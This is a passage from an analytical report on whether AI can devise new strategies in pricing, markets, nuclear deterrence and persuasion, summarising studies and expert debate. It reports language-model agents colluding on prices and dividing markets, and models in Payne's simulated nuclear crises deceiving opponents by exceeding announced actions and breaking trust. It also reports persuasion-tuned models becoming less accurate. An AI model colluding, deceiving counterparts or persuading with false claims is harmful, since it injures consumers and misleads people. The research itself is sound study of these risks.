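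Small changes in the wording of instructions had large effects on prices. Instructions that repeated the goal of long-term profit led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned selling more by charging less. When Fish and colleagues reset some simulations and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, the model set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that reasoning about avoiding price wars helped cause the high prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models selling several products divided the market among themselves, another old cartel practice.

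More intelligent people may also be more likely to find this strategy. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills undercut their competitors, got into more price wars and made less profit.

### Choosing ventures and inventing them

These programs ended up with familiar strategies, which is consistent with Felin and Zenger's 2018 claim that "innovative strategies depend more on novel, well-reasoned theories than on well-crunched numbers". In their view, a firm succeeds by acting on a belief about the world that its rivals don't share. Data from the existing market can't show whether the belief is right, because nobody has acted on it yet.

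In 2008 Airbnb's founders approached seven investors. Five turned them down and two didn't reply. Data on hotels gave little reason to expect that travellers would pay to sleep in strangers' homes. The founders' theory was that photographs, reviews and payment through a website could create enough trust. But most unusual business theories are wrong, so a firm also needs to judge which ones are worth pursuing.

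*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tested that kind of judgement on 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered the predictions in autumn 2025, before anyone knew the results. Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and compared every pair of projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers shared the same task, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects.

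| | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' funds captured by its own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Below 50% |

(The paper's introduction gives the best investor's accuracy as roughly 60% rather than 67%.)

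The best model clearly beat the managers on overall ranking. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, because a gap that large would occur about 6% of the time if the two were equally good. The managers did much better at identifying the most successful projects than their overall ranking suggests, so an investor who could back only five projects might have done as well with the managers as with most of the models.

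The tournament is good evidence that AI can choose well among ventures people have already thought of, which is a form of better execution. It doesn't test Felin and Zenger's claim about where new strategies come from, as the paper acknowledges. None of the models proposed a product, and no competitor responded to their choices. In a better test, AI systems and entrepreneurs would propose ventures, experts would record which of the ideas they already knew, and the ventures would then be launched.

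The tax and auction programs are partial evidence against the sceptics, because they found designs outside existing theory by searching, without first forming an explicit theory. But people had to build a simulation and define success for them. Airbnb's founders had no such simulation or definition of success.

### Hayek's dispersed knowledge

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners can't run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. Prices let people use each other's knowledge without having to share it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

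Greater intelligence could solve part of this problem. A planner with better computers could calculate more, and one that read every invoice and tracked every ship could learn much of what the shipper knows. Either planner would have more trouble with information that people have a reason to hide.

Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's valuation are each equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100, and each person knows only their own figure. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rule can then achieve every worthwhile trade if both people are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them. Under the best rule, they trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least $25 more than the seller's cost, which achieves about 84% of the possible gains. A more intelligent designer can't improve on that figure. An AI system could get round the limit by inferring the seller's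 cost from other evidence, but sellers would then have a reason to hide that evidence too.

Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Before Airbnb, even travellers might not have known what they would pay for a stranger's spare room. An AI planner would have to run trials to find out, as firms do.

Markets can also work well without intelligent traders. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran double auctions, in which buyers and sellers call out prices, with programs that chose their offers at random but never traded at a loss. These programs achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in double auctions and found that they approached the equilibrium price more slowly than people do, or never reached it, and allocated goods less efficiently. The results varied a lot between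 models. The rules of a market can evidently matter more than its traders' knowledge of the world.

### How fast a market method loses value

A trader who finds a new way to predict share prices makes money until others copy it, much as an attacker gains most from a new option before the defender learns to counter it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked trading strategies based on 97 characteristics that academic papers had linked to higher or lower share returns. Compared with returns in the periods the original papers studied, returns were 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

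A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would therefore earn 7.4% between the end of that data and publication, and 4.2% afterwards. The first drop is probably due at least partly to luck in the original data, so McLean and Pontiff attribute only the second, equal to 32% of the original return, to investors who learned from the papers. Returns fell more for strategies that had looked most profitable, and less for those involving shares that are risky or expensive to trade, because those strategies were harder to copy.

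These are averages over many years, so they don't show how soon after publication the losses came. Investors also don't copy every published strategy. A 2020 study of 39 stock markets by Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. AI could speed up copying everywhere, since a program can read a new paper and test its strategy within hours.

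Keeping a trading method secret slows copying but doesn't remove every limit on its profits. The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, reportedly earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 using methods the firm never published. The firm kept the fund at around $10 billion for much of that time and paid out the profits, because larger trades would have moved prices against it.

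## New methods in deterrence, bargaining and persuasion

A deterrent works only if the rival knows about it, unlike a trading method, which loses value once rivals learn of it. Bargaining and persuasion also depend on what other people believe, so a method nobody else understands may be useless.

### Wohlstetter and Schelling

In 1951 RAND gave Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, a question from the US Air Force about where to base its bombers. The Air Force planned to send many of them to bases near the Soviet Union in a crisis. Wohlstetter and his colleagues worked out that a surprise attack on those bases could destroy most of the bombers on the ground. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

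Wohlstetter argued more broadly in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that a state deters an attack with the weapons it would have left afterwards, so comparing the two sides' peacetime arsenals can mislead. The surviving force has to receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets. If 80 of 100 bombers survive the attack and 80% of those remaining get through each of the four later stages, 33 destroy their targets. If only 20 survive the attack, eight do.

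The strategist Bernard Brodie had written in 1946 that a state's first step in the nuclear age was to make sure it could retaliate. Wohlstetter showed that existing plans didn't achieve this. By this report's definition, that counts as better execution, much like the correction of the 1917 shipping figures.

A nuclear threat against a state that can strike back is hard to believe because carrying it out would be irrational, as War on the Rocks explains. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can gain by giving up some of its own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy has to expect a fight. The American garrison in West Berlin couldn't have stopped a Soviet attack, but its destruction would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

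Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and a disputed territory is worth 10 to one state and 5 to the other. Nobody would believe a threat to deliberately start a war over it. But the state that values the territory more could put its forces on alert and create a 7% chance of an accidental war. Each side's expected loss is then 7, which is more than the territory is worth to the rival but less than it is worth to the state making the threat, so the rival should back down.

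These ideas had precedents. Ancient generals burned bridges, and before the First World War the French general Ferdinand Foch reportedly said he needed only one British soldier and would make sure that soldier was killed. Rulers had also long taken risks to frighten each other, but they could usually hope to win if war came. Schelling explained how a state could bargain with the risk of a war that both sides would lose.

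Strategists could have responded to nuclear weapons without accepting mutual vulnerability. In the 1950s the commanders of the US bomber force planned to destroy Soviet aircraft before they could take off, and Soviet military writers went on preparing to win a nuclear war. The theory of deterrence eventually led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which would have made little sense to earlier strategists. The two superpowers promised to leave nearly all their own cities without missile defences, so that neither would doubt the other's ability to retaliate. This change, transformational in Boden's sense, came mostly from reasoning, because nobody could test the theory by experiment.

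It is still hard to know how much of the peace since 1945 was due to deterrence and how much to luck. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) recalls that a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack in 1983. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement and reported the warning as a malfunction.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

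In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models handle this kind of bargaining. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

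On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither could see what the other was choosing. Payne adapted the 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, from the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

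In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of using tactical nuclear weapons or a higher level. That figure may overstate actual use, because two of the five higher levels are threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear-level actions led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

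The models often deceived each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents did not adjust, although they could see its recent record. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then suddenly threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

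The models couldn't have invented a new kind of move, because the rules gave them a fixed list. They could only be original in how they combined announcements with actions, and those combinations were familiar. One was to build trust with small promises before breaking a large one, as confidence tricksters do. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, which is the idea behind Schelling's "rationality of irrationality" and Richard Nixon's "madman theory". GPT-5.2 once struck after a series of empty signals, much as Egypt attacked in 1973 after repeated exercises had made Israel slow to recognise preparations for a real attack.

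Payne concludes that the models reasoned in ways that scholars of international relations would recognise. The models' training data probably included much writing about Schelling and Kahn, so this doesn't show that they worked out the ideas themselves.

The amount of escalation is weak evidence of how AI would behave in a real crisis. The rules awarded territory to the side that escalated further, and in one scenario the models were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Payne also had no human players for comparison. A better test of originality would let the models describe their own moves.

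### Cicero and the need to be understood

An earlier program, Meta's Cicero, negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players control the European powers of the early 20th century, make private deals and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. A planning system chose its moves and decided what to propose, and a language model turned the proposals into messages.

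Cicero's designers kept its play close to human habits because a program that learns only by playing itself can develop a strategy that may not work with human players. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta had trained such a program on a version of Diplomacy without messages. It was superhuman in a two-player form of the game, but with seven players its strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had learned from human games. A player can win a two-sided contest with moves its opponent doesn't understand, but other players will probably reject an alliance offer that makes no sense to them.

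Cicero's success came mostly from better execution of its moves rather than from its conversation. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games with human players in 2024 and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people on the board but was not very good at persuading or deceiving them.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Programs may be able to cooperate in a way that people can't. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Player A's points come first in each pair.

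| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they expected to play many times, each could punish a defection later, but two states that are each considering a surprise nuclear attack may never get a second round.

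In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz supposed that each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. One such program, the copy-checker, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

| | B submits copy-checker | B submits "always defect" | B submits "always cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
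| A submits copy-checker | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| A submits "always defect" | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| A submits "always cooperate" | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If B submits the copy-checker, A gets 3 by submitting it too. Any other program would make B's program defect, so A could get at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither can gain by changing programs, and they cooperate even though they play only once. Tennenholtz proved more generally that in any one-shot game, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself. They don't rule out bad outcomes, because two players who submit "always defect" are also in equilibrium.

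The copy-checker is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's text makes it defect. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld described a sturdier program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation contains another until one cooperates outright, and that choice passes back up the chain. They always cooperate, after about 100 levels of simulation on average. A program that always defects against one of them averages only 1.04 points.

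People already make conditional commitments. For example, several US states have passed a law that would give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough states have joined. Promises like this rely on courts or on the parties' need to deal with each other again, while Tennenholtz's programs need neither. Human leaders couldn't do the same thing even with more time, because a president can't show another government exactly how he will decide. Program equilibrium is therefore one of the clearest candidates for a new method in statecraft, although game theorists have known about it for more than 20 years.

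States would have to meet several conditions before they could use it:

- The program has to make the decision. If a leader can overrule it, its code doesn't reveal what the state will do.
- Each state needs proof that the code it reads is the code that is running. A chip can produce a signed fingerprint of its software, but the other state then has to trust the chip.
- Each state has to be able to work out what the other's code will do. Reading the billions of numbers in a large neural network isn't enough.
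- The program has to control everything that matters. A state could run honest code on its declared missiles and hide others.
- Showing the code must not give away too much. The researchers who beat KataGo found its blind spot by practising against a copy.

The proof has to be much stronger when being deceived would be a disaster. Suppose A submits the copy-checker and believes with probability *q* that B is running the copy-checker it has shown. If B is lying, B defects and A gets 0. A expects 3*q* points, compared with 1 from always defecting, so A should cooperate if *q* is above one third. But if being deceived means a successful nuclear attack, worth −100 instead of 0, A should cooperate only if 3*q* − 100(1 − *q*) is greater than 1, which requires *q* to be above about 98%.

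Arms inspectors have a similar problem, since they have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing how neutrons pass through the object and through a known warhead, in a way that cancels out the design information. It is therefore possible in some cases to prove something without revealing everything, but nobody has shown how to do it for all the systems that control a state's armed forces.

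### What makes AI persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to focus on facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point on average. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

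*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments involving 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated it again. The debaters who took part had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

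| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points, compared with an unrelated chat) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the different groups of humans.

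The researchers then invited the debaters back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In a comparison that used each experiment's own AI results, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 after the coaching. The debaters themselves improved by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

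Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This is strong evidence that the AI won by delivering more facts and arguments. The normal version made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their minds. False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which conversations contained more false claims.

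The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims (54%) to each debater's conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and only tied. The debaters' claims may each have been more persuasive, or the debaters may have had other skills that the count doesn't measure.

None of this required a new technique. People have always tried to win arguments with evidence, and the researchers told the models to use it. Even the 2025 models trained to persuade did so largely by giving more information. A debater with a team preparing answers might match some of the AI's output, but the experiment prevented this by disabling copying and pasting. A campaign would struggle to provide such a team for every voter, so AI makes a familiar method practical on a much larger scale.

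AI was also more persuasive when small amounts of money were at stake. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

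The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. A foreign minister negotiating over territory has advisers, time to check the facts and strong reasons not to concede. The results are more relevant to elections and public campaigns than to such negotiations, and they don't refute Weisiger's doubt that AI could talk people out of their core interests.

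### Could AI undermine secure retaliation?

Persuasion works within the existing balance of power, but a state that no longer feared nuclear retaliation could change that balance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, former White House official Nikita Lalwani named three ways to remove that fear. A state could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the rival's launch orders, or build missile defences able to stop any weapons that survived.

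Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that finding submarines and intercepting missiles on a large scale has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth for a country with a large lead in AI. It could then afford huge fleets of radar satellites, laser sensors and underwater drones to find submarines, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in space. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he says a state able to disarm all others without unacceptable damage to itself would have a decisive strategic advantage.

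Pimpale's numbers don't quite support his conclusion. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it has to stop costs $1 million. Defence becomes the better investment when the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

Even a tenfold reduction would be difficult. Pimpale reports that research and administration account for 49–69% of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI did all that work for nothing, production would still cost 31–51% of the current total. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by 68–80%. Pimpale replies that much of the price of components is itself research and testing. He gives the example of a satellite's star tracker, which can cost over $100,000 but contains perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

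The technical difficulty of finding every submarine may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of the search. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lalwani's co-author, told 80,000 Hours that radar barely penetrates seawater and that modern submarines are quieter than the ocean around them. Radar satellites might detect a moving submarine's faint wake in some conditions, and Pimpale says lasers could reach a depth of 200 metres in clear weather. But submarines can change their behaviour, and navies can mislead searchers by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. AI could also run much larger deceptions. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If one carrying that many escaped and missile defences stopped 95% of them, ten would still get through.

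Horowitz points out that even after an attacker locates a mobile launcher, it has to send the position to a weapon, and the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. He thinks the number of sensors needed at sea would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, adds that a desperate state could turn to torpedoes, stealth bombers or bombs smuggled into the enemy's country, but it also notes that missile defences would only have to stop the weapons that survived the first strike.

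Nearly every method in this debate is an old one that might become cheaper or more accurate. Space-based interceptors, for example, go back to an American plan of the 1980s. If Pimpale is right, better execution of known methods could end the system of deterrence that has limited wars between great powers since the 1950s. Winter-Levy distinguishes these extensions of current methods from the possibility that AI will invent something nobody can anticipate. A new way to detect submarines through deep water would be such an invention, but it might be physically impossible, and it would require tests at sea.

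The defender also needs time to respond. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy often tracked Soviet submarines successfully, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The Soviet Union then built quieter submarines and kept its deterrent. Lalwani accepts that very rapid progress in AI could change the outcome, because a rival might have no time to develop countermeasures.

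An attacker would have to be extremely confident before acting. Lalwani asks whether a US president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even if the system were accurate, no one could prove it without a real attack.

A defender can be frightened by much weaker evidence. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that systems able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Horowitz says nobody yet has the evidence to settle whether AI will make nuclear war more likely, but he expects states to take more dangerous risks with AI if they doubt their weapons would survive. They might launch as soon as their sensors reported an attack, or give local commanders permission to fire. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose.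 By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond. Such measures could restore deterrence by making retaliation harder to prevent, but they would also make a false alarm more likely to start a war.
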